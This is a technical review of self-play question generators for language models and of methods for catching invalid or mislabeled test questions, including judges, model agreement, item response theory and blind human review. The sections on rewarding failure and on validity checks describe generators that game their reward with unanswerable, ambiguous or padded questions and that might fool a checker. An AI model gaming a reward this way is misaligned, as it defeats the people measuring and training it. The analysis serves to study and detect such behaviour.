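*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward for models that read images. Its generator looks at an unlabeled picture and writes a question about it. The system keeps the question if 25% to 75% of the solver's answers agree.

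The quantity c measures how consistent the solver's answers are, and the loop never checks whether they are correct. *R-Zero* describes the quality and correctness of self-generated data as a significant challenge in areas where no program can check the answers.

### Pseudo-labels got worse in most systems

In *R-Zero*, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from about 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. This agrees with the fall in valid questions that *Questioning the Questions* later found in the same system.

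In VisPlay, the share of correct labels, as judged by another model, ChatGLM-Flash, fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%. He and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. Difficulty can't easily explain all of it, because the accuracy of any one fixed model on the questions fell by only 3 or 4 points over the same rounds. A growing share of ambiguous or unanswerable questions would account for the rest, though the study didn't count them. The sample was small, with questions on the same 200 images in each round, so only the overall fall from 72% to 61% is clearly larger than chance.

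The best evidence comes from Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, because people checked the answers. Their system, DiagEvo, keeps a record of the solver's recurring mistakes and uses it to choose which ones the generator should target. For comparison, they also trained a version without this record, which works much like R-Zero. Qwen3.8-Max proposed answers to 200 questions from each round, and people checked every answer and corrected the wrong ones. Without the record, pseudo-label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, even though each round's labels came from a solver that had trained for longer.

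Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D²Evo*, report the opposite. As their questions became harder, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose.

| System | What the generator starts from | Rounds | Correct pseudo-labels, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Zero* | Nothing | 3 | 79% to 63% |
| He and colleagues | Unlabeled images | 3 | 72% to 61% |
| Wei and colleagues, version without the record | Nothing | 5 | 83% to 65% |
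| Zhang and colleagues, 4B model | Questions with known answers | 3 | 64.5% to 76.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B model | Questions with known answers | 3 | 65.7% to 75.3% |

The levels in the table aren't comparable, since the studies used different questions, solvers and judges of correctness. The direction of change is more informative.

### Anchor questions

D²Evo's generator receives an anchor, which is an existing mathematics problem with a worked solution, and writes a new problem on the same subject at a similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues took the anchors from a public collection, keeping only the 3,180 problems for which GPT-5.2's answer matched the recorded one. This step probably removed many defective problems. In each round the current solver attempts every anchor 32 times, and the system uses only the anchors of medium difficulty. As the solver improves, harder anchors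 replace those it has mastered.

An anchor gives the generator an example of a sound problem at the target difficulty. Without anchors, the generator has only the reward to guide it, and the reward can't distinguish a hard problem from a confusing one. D²Evo's reward is otherwise close to R-Zero's. It is at its maximum when 40 to 60% of the solver's answers agree and drops steeply outside that range. So the reward formula is unlikely to explain why the two systems moved in opposite directions.

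Several other differences might affect the accuracy of the labels. D²Evo's solver also trains on the anchors, with their known answers, and GPT-5.2 screens the pseudo-labels on the generated questions before the solver trains on them. The generator and solver are the same model, so the generator also learns from practice at solving. For the 8B model, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 65.7 to 70.3% when the model trained as a solver between the first two rounds of generator training. When Zhang and colleagues chose the anchors at random, the solver's average score in mathematics fell by about two points, but that score measures the solver's ability rather than the accuracy of the labels.

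The way Zhang and colleagues measured label accuracy may also have contributed to its rise. They had the final solver label 2,000 questions from each round's generator and checked its labels against GPT-5.2's answers. Because they used one solver throughout, the rise can't come from a solver that improved between measurements. However, that solver had most recently trained on questions from the last generator, so it may have been unusually good at those. In their measurements, R-Zero's questions were less difficult and less accurately labeled than D²Evo's, and both difficulty and accuracy soon leveled off rather than declining.

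Agreement with GPT-5.2 doesn't prove that a question is valid, either. Zhang and colleagues print 18 generated problems to show how difficulty grows, and at least two are defective. One from the first round describes an isosceles triangle with a vertex at (0, 10) and a base from (5, 10) to (15, 10), but those three points lie on one line. Another from the second round asks for the sum of the infinite geometric series 5/3 − 5/4 + 25/48 − 125/384 + ⋯, which isn't geometric because the ratios between successive terms are −3/4, −5/12 and −5/8. A solver that takes the ratio from the first two terms gets 20/21, and if GPT-5.2 does the same, the label counts as correct.

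Still, anchors are an easy precaution, and R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), also uses them. Its generator sees a few human-written examples, and its solver trains on both human-written and generated questions of medium difficulty.

### Why a majority vote repeats shared errors

Voting works when a solver's mistakes are scattered. If a solver gives the correct answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers, the correct answer will usually get the most votes.

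Suppose instead that the other 60% all go to the same wrong answer. The correct answer then wins only about 25% of the time with 11 votes, and about 2% with 101. Extra votes make the label more stable, but in this case they also make it more likely to be wrong.

One DiagEvo question is to find the sum of all real solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. An early version of the solver skipped this check, added both numbers and answered 1. If most of its attempts do the same, the pseudo-label is 1. Training then rewards the solver for the mistake, and a better model that answers 3 is marked wrong.

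Wei and colleagues tried to make the vote more reliable by also requiring the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second. Pseudo-label accuracy in the fifth round was 75% with both this rule and the record of mistakes, 72% with the record alone and 65% with neither. The rule removes questions on which two answers nearly tie, but as they acknowledge, it can't catch an error that most attempts share. If 8 of 12 attempts at the square-root problem give 1 and 4 give 3, the question passes with the wrong label because the agreement is 67% and the lead is two to one.

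A test labeled by the target's own votes therefore can't reveal the target's most consistent mistakes, since they become the reference answers.

### Rewarding failure

A reward of 1 minus the solver's accuracy is highest for problems that nobody can solve, and using pseudo-labels hardly changes this. If ten attempts at a meaningless question give ten different answers, one of them becomes the label and matches itself, so the accuracy is 10% and the reward is 0.9.

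The main sign of this kind of exploitation is a growing number of questions that the solver never gets right or answers differently each time. Valid but hard questions can produce the same pattern, so it helps to give them all to a stronger solver, which should do better on most hard questions but has no advantage on a question without an answer.

### Rewarding about 50% success

A target of 50% agreement removes much of the incentive to write hopeless questions. In the example with ten different answers, c is 0.1, so R-Zero's reward is only 0.2. But an ambiguous question with two readings, each picked by the solver half the time, gets the full reward of 1. The questions with the highest reward are therefore also those where a vote gives little guidance about the answer.

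The generator in *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), another system for questions about images, learned a different shortcut. Without quality control, it increasingly wrote questions that required the solver to estimate quantities or physical values that can't be determined from a single picture. Such questions produce uncertain, dispersed answers, which is close to what the generator is rewarded for. The share of questions that were valid and correctly labeled fell below 10% in the later stages of training.

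A narrowing range of topics is therefore a warning sign, as is growing question length. In RISE, questions collapsed toward a few categories such as mathematics and counting. In the version of DiagEvo without the record of mistakes, the average question grew from 46 to 169 words, and Wei and colleagues give an example of a question that gains story text but no new constraints. With the record, length stayed near 73 words after the second round while the questions still became harder. An evaluator can also look for questions on which two answers receive almost equal votes and check whether both answers are defensible.

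### Adding a validity check

In RISE, a model also judges whether each question is well formed, can be answered from the image, and fits the skill the generator labeled it with. A question that passes earns the generator an extra 0.2. The difficulty reward is the smaller of c and 1 − c, so it is at most 0.5, and the generator can earn up to another 0.2 for covering a neglected skill.

Passing the check thus adds to the reward but is not required to earn it. Excluding the skill bonus, an invalid question that splits the solver's answers evenly earns 0.5, while a valid question on which 90% of the answers agree earns 0.3. The generator can therefore still earn reward from invalid questions, although it earns more from valid ones of equal difficulty. To remove this incentive, a designer could multiply the whole reward by the result of the check, so that questions that fail earn nothing.

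RISE does apply a strict condition later, when it selects questions for the solver's training. Each question must pass the validity check, and the checking model must also accept the pseudo-label. In a version of RISE without its third component, skill balancing, 60 training steps with the check raised the solver's average score on seven benchmarks from 48.2 to 51.7. Without the check, the score fell to 44.9.

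A generator can also earn the bonus by getting an invalid question past the checker. RISE uses the current solver as its checker, so a detail that the solver misreads in a picture may mislead the checker too. Xu and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with those of a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The checker caught about 90% of the defective samples, and about 70% of the samples it rejected were defective. At those rates, if half of the candidates were defective, about 14% of those that passed would still be defective. The checker didn't get noticeably worse during training, which is some evidence that the generator hadn't learned to fool it. If a generator did learn this in a longer search, the pass rate would keep rising while an outside reviewer found no improvement.

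### Requiring a program that runs

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) avoids pseudo-labels. Its generator writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. In one type of question, the solver has to predict the output from the program and the input. This is a stricter use of computed answers than those in the last section, because the program is itself the prompt, so the two can't describe different problems.

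The generator's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a question solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and a question never solved gets 0. The rule throws out some valid questions that are too hard for the solver. This is reasonable in training, because the solver learns little from them, but it also discards the questions most useful for finding consistent failures.

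Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined 800 questions from different stages of training and found that later ones were harder. So harder questions don't have to have worse reference answers, as long as the answers come from running code. Chae and colleagues also replaced the reward with one that peaks at 50% success. Final accuracy fell by 2%, so they suspect that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design. They tested only one system with two small models.

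A generator can still earn reward here with a poor question. Suppose a program performs thousands of steps of arithmetic and returns the last digit of the result. A solver that can't follow the program and guesses among ten digits has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so the generator often earns the reward. The reference answer is correct and the solver does fail, but the failure shows only that it can't do long calculations without a computer. A success rate close to chance is the sign of such a question.

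Other types of question reintroduce ambiguity. If the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, several inputs may work, so the grader has to run the proposed input instead of comparing it with the recorded one. If the solver has to infer a program from a few examples, many programs fit the examples but behave differently elsewhere. This ambiguity is visible when two responses reproduce every example shown but receive different marks.

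### Using these methods to find test questions

A solver can improve by training on labels that are too unreliable for a test. After three rounds of training, VisPlay's solvers scored higher on outside benchmarks than before, although about 39% of the pseudo-labels were wrong by then. Xu and colleagues explain that a majority answer is often more reliable than a single attempt, so learning to match it helps on average, and that a solver may get useful practice from a question even when its label is wrong. For someone using one of these generators to build a test, the fact that its solver improved is therefore not evidence that its questions are sound.

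By the selection formula, wrong labels can cause most of a target's apparent failures in a test. The target in the earlier example fails 95% of invalid questions and 10% of valid ones. If 17% of labels were wrong, as in the first round of Wei and colleagues' comparison version, about 66% of its apparent failures would be false. That share would be about 84% with the 35% of wrong labels in the fifth round, and about 74% even with the 23.5% in D²Evo's last round.

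An evaluator should take reference answers from a source other than the target model, preferably by computing them, and start the generator from checked anchor questions. Estimating the error rate separately for each round also helps, because a single rate for the whole search can hide an increase in the later rounds, where the hardest questions are. If the rate rises, the evaluator can stop the search or go back to an earlier generator.

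The reward should also fit the purpose. If the purpose is to find weaknesses, the generator could be rewarded only when the target fails and a model from a third developer reaches the reference answer. This would exclude most unanswerable questions and many wrong labels, but also questions that no available model can solve. An ambiguous question would still earn the reward if the target answered one interpretation and the other model answered the one used for the reference answer.

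## Automatic checks for invalid questions

Even carefully written test sets contain some invalid questions, and a set of several thousand is too large for experts to read in full. Evaluators therefore run automatic checks first. Every check also removes some valid questions, which tend to be hard ones.

In the running example, the target fails 57 invalid questions and 94 valid ones. Suppose a check catches 60% of the invalid questions and wrongly drops 15% of the real failures. About 23 invalid questions and 80 real failures remain, so the check lowers the invalid share of failures from 38% to 22% but loses 14 real failures. The invalid share stays higher for a stronger target. If the target fails only 2% of the valid questions, the check leaves 23 invalid questions and 16 real failures, so 59% of the reported failures are still invalid.

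The table lists four checks in the order an evaluator would usually run them.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Wrongly removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge reads each question | Missing information, contradictions, graders that reject correct answers | Plausible but wrong reference answers | Questions too hard for the judge |
| Several strong models answer, and their agreement against the reference answer raises a flag | Wrong reference answers | Mistakes that the models share with the generator | Questions on which strong models share a misconception |
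| Statistics on the responses of many models | Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass | Questions that every model fails | Valid questions with a very convincing wrong answer |
| The evaluator drops the hardest questions | Most unanswerable and mislabeled questions | Invalid questions that some model passes | Valid questions beyond every model |

### An LLM judge reads the question

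An evaluator can have a judge solve a question without seeing the reference answer, then compare the two answers. It can also show the judge the reference answer and ask only whether that answer meets every condition in the prompt. This is easier than solving the question, so it can work on some questions that the judge couldn't solve.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for questions that train a model to search the web. In some of its checks, a judge considers the reference answer and a common alternative. If the judge prefers the alternative, the reference answer is probably wrong. If neither answer fits the prompt, the question contradicts itself, and if both fit, it is underspecified. For the earlier question about the days between 3 March and 10 March, both 6 and 7 fit, so the judge should reject it as underspecified.

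*PolyRoute* (2026), a test in which models route messages to departments, included a blind check of its labels. One family of models had produced the labels, and a model from another family labeled all 322 test questions without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched on 313 questions (97%). Seven of the nine disagreements involved messages labeled "other", a category with a vague boundary. For example, a payment problem caused by an outage could reasonably go to more than one department.

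Seeing the reference answer can sway a judge. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, GPT-5.4 judged each reference answer after reading strong models' arguments for and against it. The researchers reviewed its verdicts and found that it sometimes endorsed the reference answer when another answer was also acceptable. A blind judge avoids this influence, but on a hard question it may disagree with the reference answer because it made a mistake. It therefore makes sense to run the blind check first and then show the judge both answers.

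Judges catch some faults better than others. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, along with the reference answers and several model responses. Human reviewers found about 30 of the questions invalid, and the paper reports o1's precision, the share of its flags that were right, as 98%. With only 30 invalid questions, no whole number of flags gives that figure, so it may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Either way, it is weak evidence of how well judges check hard questions, because in 93% of the invalid GSM8K questions the grader was at fault, which is easy to spot from the responses. BenchMaker's judge caught only three of six generated questions with a wrong or missing correct option.

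For *BenchMarker*, an unrelated toolkit with a similar name, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had 23 models judge multiple-choice questions against 19 writing rules from education research. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels 82% of the time, but a judge that never flagged a violation would have matched 74%. Some rules concern style, such as putting numerical options in order, and breaking them doesn't make a question invalid. Someone building a hard test set should use only the rules that affect validity, such as having a single correct answer.

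Valid questions removed by mistake are easy to overlook because people rarely read the deleted questions. *PADMÉ* (2026) generates pairs of examples for testing LLM judges, each with a label for the better one. Human annotators reviewed 36 pairs that its first filter had rejected and agreed with the label on 14 (39%). An evaluator can run the same test by reading a few dozen rejected questions.

Evaluators can also repair ambiguous questions. In *InfoSynth* (2026), a model rewrites generated programming problems to settle unclear edge cases. Most of the tested models then scored 5 to 15% higher. In a manual check of 100 problems per dataset, no rewrite had altered the core question. Scores may have risen because the problems were less ambiguous, but the clearer statements may also have made them easier.

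### Strong models agree against the reference answer

In the next check, several strong models answer each question without seeing the reference answer. The evaluator flags a question if the models agree on an answer that differs from the reference. This targets mislabeled questions, which a judge often accepts.

The check assumes that independent solvers rarely make the same mistake. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four models that are each right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on only 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, of the questions.

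SALUS audits tests in which a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. People wrote these questions and the reference queries. Four models each write a query, and SALUS compares the results with those of the reference query. It also compares the structure of the queries and looks for mismatches with the question (a question that asks "how many" should lead to a count). From these signals it learns which model to trust on which kind of query, without human labels.

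Two PhD students reviewed 200 random questions from BIRD, a widely used test of this kind, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found errors in 68 (34%). A simple majority vote of the four models caught 88% of these with a precision of 71%, while SALUS caught 91% with a precision of 81%. On a larger set of 298 questions, SALUS caught all 14 ambiguous ones but only 4 of the 7 that involved inconsistent data. All four models queried the same faulty data, so their results gave little sign of a problem.

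SALUS's 81% precision depends on the high error rate in BIRD. SALUS wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 valid questions, or 11%. At the same rates, if a set of 1,000 questions had 60 invalid ones, it would catch 55 of them but also flag about 107 valid questions, so only a third of its flags would be right.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found even lower precision on eight cybersecurity tests. Most of the models disagreed with the reference answer on 1,140 questions. An automated verifier that searched for sources checked 998 of these and found that the reference answer was wrong in 24% of cases and right in 65%. Deleting every flagged question would therefore have removed almost three correctly labeled questions for each mislabeled one. These shares are estimates too, because the verifier was automated.

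A coding mistake can also hide most of the conflicts between the models' answers and the reference answers. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of their software that filled in missing model answers with the reference answers. When they fixed this, the number of questions on which the models unanimously contradicted the reference rose elevenfold. They now treat an unreadable response as an abstention.

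### When models share mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers across questions, which removes any real link between the models, lowered the figure to 26 to 27%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

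*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers if they come from the same developer, use the same architecture or are similar in size. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong, while random answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models also shared more errors. The strongest available checkers therefore tend to make the same mistakes, even if they come from different companies.

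If a checker shares the generator's mistake, the mislabeled question stays in the set. Checkers can also share a mistake with the target, which can lead the evaluator to delete a valid question. For example, suppose the generator correctly records 2 as the number of primes between 50 and 60, but the target and all the checkers wrongly count 51 as prime and answer 3. The evaluator then deletes the question as mislabeled, although it exposed a real weakness in the target. The checkers should therefore come from different developers than the generator and the target.

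Evaluators can measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a set of graduate-level science questions five times and pairs every run of one model with every run of the other. Among the pairs in which at least one answer is wrong, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. A low share on a trusted test would be a good reason to use one model to check the other, although the share may differ in another subject.

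Unanimous disagreement with the reference answer doesn't by itself show whether the question, the grader or the models are at fault. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six cases in which four models agreed on an answer that the test counted as wrong. It attributes two to the grader and four to shared habits of the models. In one of those four, the models answered 1,900 kJ per mole and the reference answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. These are the same quantity in different units, so the question is at fault unless the prompt asked for a value per gram.

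### Strong models fail what weak models pass

With results from many models, an evaluator can check which models fail a question as well as how many. Stronger models succeed more often on sound questions, but this pattern can reverse on mislabeled ones. For example, if the reference answer for the number of primes below 30 is 9, a strong model that gives the correct answer, 10, is marked wrong, while a weak model that miscounts may answer 9 and be marked correct.

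Item response theory, which researchers developed for tests of human ability, describes this pattern with a curve. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A version with two more parameters gives the chance of success as

c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance that a very weak model guesses the reference answer, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives it. The ceiling should be near 1 for a sound question, but it is near 0 for a mislabeled one because stronger models give the reference answer less often.

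*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used this version on 114 models and almost 21,000 questions from seven tests. The method fits each question's curve once with the ceiling at 1 and once with the ceiling at 0, and flags the question if the second fits better. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled, excluding questions with more than one acceptable answer.

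These percentages rely on GPT-5.4's verdicts, although the researchers also read the most suspicious questions themselves. A much simpler method, ranking the questions by how many of the ten strongest models' answers differed from the reference answer, did almost as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses correlations between questions to find flawed ones. If a single ability explains the scores, models that pass one question should tend to pass the others, so a question with a low or negative average correlation with the rest is suspicious. The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each. At best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. Stanford HAI's own article on the work, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks,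 but the paper gives it as the maximum ("up to 84%").

One flawed question, from a safety test for negative stereotypes, asked in slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) who runs a technology company. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

Both methods need many models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten developers. Few evaluators will run that many on a newly generated question set. In the item-response audit, precision among the 100 most suspicious questions was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

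The Beam report's difficulty filter uses only two models, a strong one and a weak one. It keeps a question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points above the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. This removes questions that the weak model gets right more often than the strong one, since these often have a plausible but incorrect reference answer. But as written, the rule keeps questions that neither model ever gets right, so it doesn't remove those with a wrong reference answer that neither model reproduces.

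The statistics can also flag a valid question with a very convincing wrong answer, because weak models guess at random and stronger models converge on that answer. The item-response audit flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, where experts designed the wrong options to fool non-specialists. The researchers attribute most of these flags to this effect, but they assumed that every GPQA answer was correct because they couldn't judge the science, so some of the six may be faulty.

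Both methods can also be unreliable when a set contains only the target's failures. They infer a model's ability from the benchmark's own questions, most of which are normally sound. But most of the questions a strong target fails may be invalid, and the highest scores may then go to models that share the generator's mistakes. It's safer to estimate ability from all the generated questions, or from a separate test, before looking at the failures.

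Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried to check questions without needing many models. They used the probabilities that three small models assigned to the options, and replaced the wrong options with the names of cities. This makes a sound question trivial, so a question that models still fail is suspicious. They found 30 such questions in four benchmarks, but in 21 of them the method caused the failure. For example, if a question asks which option is not a mammal, a city is also a correct answer.

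They then compared their flags with an expert review of 373 questions, which had found 9 flawed. Their method flagged two of these and nothing else, a recall of 0.22. Adding an LLM classifier raised recall to 0.44 (four of the nine) but produced seven false alarms. With only nine flaws these figures are rough, but an evaluator clearly can't treat an unflagged question as sound.

### The questions that no model gets right

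Response statistics can't separate invalid questions from hard ones when every model fails. The item-response audit set such questions aside before fitting its curves, and the researchers read all 27 on which every generative model had rejected the recorded answer. They judged 22 mislabeled and the other 5 to have two acceptable answers. This supports dropping the hardest questions, as RankJudge's builders did with their hardest 5%. But 25 of the 27 were choices between two responses, and more than 100 models are unlikely to all fail a sound question of that kind. Every model may fail an open-ended research question because it is hard.

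Builders of training data routinely drop questions that no sampled solution gets right. *MindLoom* (2026) samples three solutions to each generated question and excludes the question if all three are wrong, because that leaves no verified solution to train on. *Magistral* (2025) samples 16 answers to each problem and removes problems that remain unsolved, along with those where most samples agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

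Dropping unsolved problems does little harm in training but much more in a test meant to find weaknesses. Keeping only the questions that at least one model answers the same way as the reference will remove most wrong reference answers, but it will also remove the valid questions that none of the models can solve, which the search was meant to find.

The next table applies several rules to the running example. The figures for the third rule assume that at least one other strong model reaches the reference answer on 74 of the 94 real failures and on 6 of the 57 invalid questions. The last row uses the earlier assumption that the target always fails all 57 invalid questions and 38 of the valid ones.

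| Rule | Invalid questions left | Real failures left | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57 | 94 | 38% |
| A check that catches 60% and wrongly drops 15% | 23 | 80 | 22% |
| Keep questions that another strong model answers as the reference does | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Drop questions that the target fails four times out of four | 0 | 56 | 0% |

The last rule gives a perfectly clean set that contains none of the target's consistent weaknesses.

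The Colombian law test illustrates how many questions these rules could remove. The best of the 15 models scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the reference answers are correct, requiring at least one model to match the reference answer would drop 1.6% of the questions, or about 17% of those the best model fails. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, so requiring the majority to match would drop 15.7% of the questions, more than the 9.5% the best model fails.

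Keeping only the questions that certain models answered correctly also favors those models' scores. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) repeated its analysis on only those generated mathematics questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had answered correctly, and accuracy still fell as the number of steps grew. But these two models' scores on that subset can't be fairly compared with those of other models, because at least one of the two had already answered each question correctly.

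The dilemma is less severe when the reference answer comes from a program, an exhaustive search or a machine-checked proof, because the failure of every model is then weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. For other questions, an unrelated model can check a full worked solution, as FLAME's verifier does, even if no model can find the solution alone.

Evaluators can also keep every question. PolyRoute keeps its full test and reports scores on the 313 agreed questions as a secondary result. Similarly, someone searching for failures can keep two lists, one for questions on which another model reached the reference answer and one for the rest. In the running example, the first list has 74 real failures and 6 invalid questions. The second has 71 questions, and a person would have to read them all to find the 20 real failures, which no model solved.

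## Human validation

After the automatic checks, people still have to read some of the remaining failures to estimate how many are invalid. Their estimate depends on which questions they read and what they see before judging each one.

### Choosing the questions

An evaluator needs two random samples. One, drawn from everything the generator wrote before any filtering, estimates the base error rate. The other, drawn from the target's failures, estimates the share of failures that are invalid questions. In the running example, a random sample of 50 of the 1,000 generated questions would include about 3 invalid ones and only 7 or 8 failures, too few to estimate that share.

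Together, the samples also give g in the selection formula, the rate at which the target fails invalid questions. It equals the invalid share of failures times the overall failure rate, divided by the base error rate. In the example, that is 38% × 15.1% / 6%, or about 95%.

Suppose the evaluator has run the check that leaves 23 invalid questions among 103 failures. Reviewers read 50 of the 103 and find 11 invalid, so they estimate that 22% of the failures are invalid, with an exact 95% interval of about 12 to 36%. This interval assumes that the 50 came from a much larger set. Here they are almost half of the failures, so the real uncertainty is about a quarter smaller. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

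If reviewers find nothing wrong in n questions, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n sound questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is near 3/n. So 50 clean questions show that the rate is probably below 6%, and it takes 300 to show that it is probably below 1%. The intervals given earlier for FLAME are two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

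An evaluator can also review more of the hard questions and correct for the oversampling afterward. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tampered ML* for a test of scientific judgment. Each item pairs a description of a published machine learning experiment with a copy into which a model has inserted one flaw, and the model being tested has to pick the sounder design. The researchers grouped the items by how many of three strong models got them right and had people review some from each group.

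| Strong models that were right | Items in the test | Reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Reviewers accepted 79% of the 210 items they read. Weighting each group by its size in the test raises this to 86%, with an interval of 81 to 91%. The same figures imply that the 519 items that at least two models failed, 28% of the test, contain about 63% of the ambiguous and invalid ones. The weighting assumes that the reviewed items resemble the rest of their group, but 82 of them came from a wider pool of papers and aren't in the test.

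Reviewers who know that a strong model failed every question they are reviewing may look for faults. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja et al., 2026) avoided this when experts reviewed questions from its human-written bioengineering test, which has 380 multiple-choice questions. The experts received a shuffled list of the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that all the models had answered correctly, without being told which were which. They wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest.

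The 5 easy questions that the experts wanted revised serve as a control. They may have real faults that didn't cause the models to fail, or the experts may ask for changes to a quarter of any questions they see. Either way, the search for model failures can't explain all 16 revision requests. Asking for a revision is also a weaker judgment than calling a question invalid, and the experts wanted to remove only 2 of the 40 questions.

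### Who reviews, and for how long

Reviewers have to know a question's subfield, not just its subject. Ansari and colleagues matched each physics problem to an auditor who worked in its area. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of office work, 71 experts in eight professions recorded how well they knew each task, and in 98.9% of the 1,011 answers they were familiar or very familiar with it. These ratings are easy to collect, and they let an evaluator set aside the verdicts of people who were guessing.

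Reviewers should have no stake in the questions. Ye and colleagues drew their reviewers from the research groups that had written the test, and some may have recognized who wrote the questions.

The time people spend on validation varies widely. The online participants who judged GPT-4o's tasks for Lu and colleagues took just under a minute each, while FLAME's experts took about 24 minutes. Three full-time professionals who checked a model's verdicts on programming tasks for *SWE-Cycle* (2026) averaged one task an hour. At that rate, one person would need 118 working days to check the 946 cases they covered.

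Pay for human validation also varies widely. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test of questions with several correct options, paid five people 1.2 cents per label to judge whether the text was clear, which is too little to pay for solving the questions. It paid the experienced annotators who checked the answers at least $35 an hour. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), an insurance test, four claims experts re-decided a sample of cases and received the equivalent of 35 days' regular pay.

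Validators who are paid for each question they accept have a reason to pass doubtful ones. Paying them by the hour or for each question they read removes that incentive. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests models on faulty laboratory protocols, paid its experts $10 for each protocol they kept, which may be fair pay for finding good material but not for checking questions.

### Solving the question before seeing the answer

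A reviewer who sees the reference answer first tends to look for a route to it. If the question is ambiguous, they will probably find the reading that fits and never notice the other one. The remedy is to have them answer the question first. A review could run like this:

1. The reviewer sees only the prompt. They write an answer, any assumption they had to make, and how confident they are.
2. The software locks that answer, then shows the reference answer and the target's answer in random order, without labels.
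3. The reviewer marks each of the two as acceptable or not and gives a reason.
4. The software reveals the labels and any worked solution. The reviewer records a final verdict of valid, invalid or uncertain, and the evaluator keeps the earlier answers as well.

The marks in step 3 nearly settle what went wrong, as the invented questions from the beginning illustrate.

| The reviewer accepts | Likely verdict | Example |
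|---|---|---|
| Only the reference answer | Real failure | 10 primes below 30, and the target said 9 |
| Only the target's answer | Mislabeled, or unanswerable if the target said so | 9 primes in the reference, and the target said 10 |
| Both, with different meanings | Ambiguous | 6 days and 7 days |
| Both, with the same meaning | Wrongly graded | 0.375 and 3/8 |
| Neither | Invalid, though the target may be wrong too | 9 primes in the reference, and the target said 11 |

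Solving a whole programming task takes a reviewer too long. The reviewer can instead list everything the prompt requires before opening the hidden tests. Any test that checks for something not on the list needs a second look.

Ebadian and colleagues ran a blind stage. Each reviewer saw the two designs in random order, chose the sounder one, and only then learned which one contained the planted flaw and what the flaw was. The blind choice predicted the verdict.

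| Blind choice | Items | Then judged valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original design | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| The flawed design | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The second and third rows are harder to interpret. In 52 cases the reviewer missed the flaw, or preferred the flawed design, and then accepted the item as valid after reading the explanation. Some of these reviewers had surely overlooked a real flaw, but others may have deferred to the explanation. Counting only the verdicts that match the blind choice, 54% of the reviewed items are valid. Counting all the final verdicts, 79% are. Ebadian and colleagues use the final verdicts, and say that the blind stage was meant to get reviewers to engage with the designs rather than to measure their skill.

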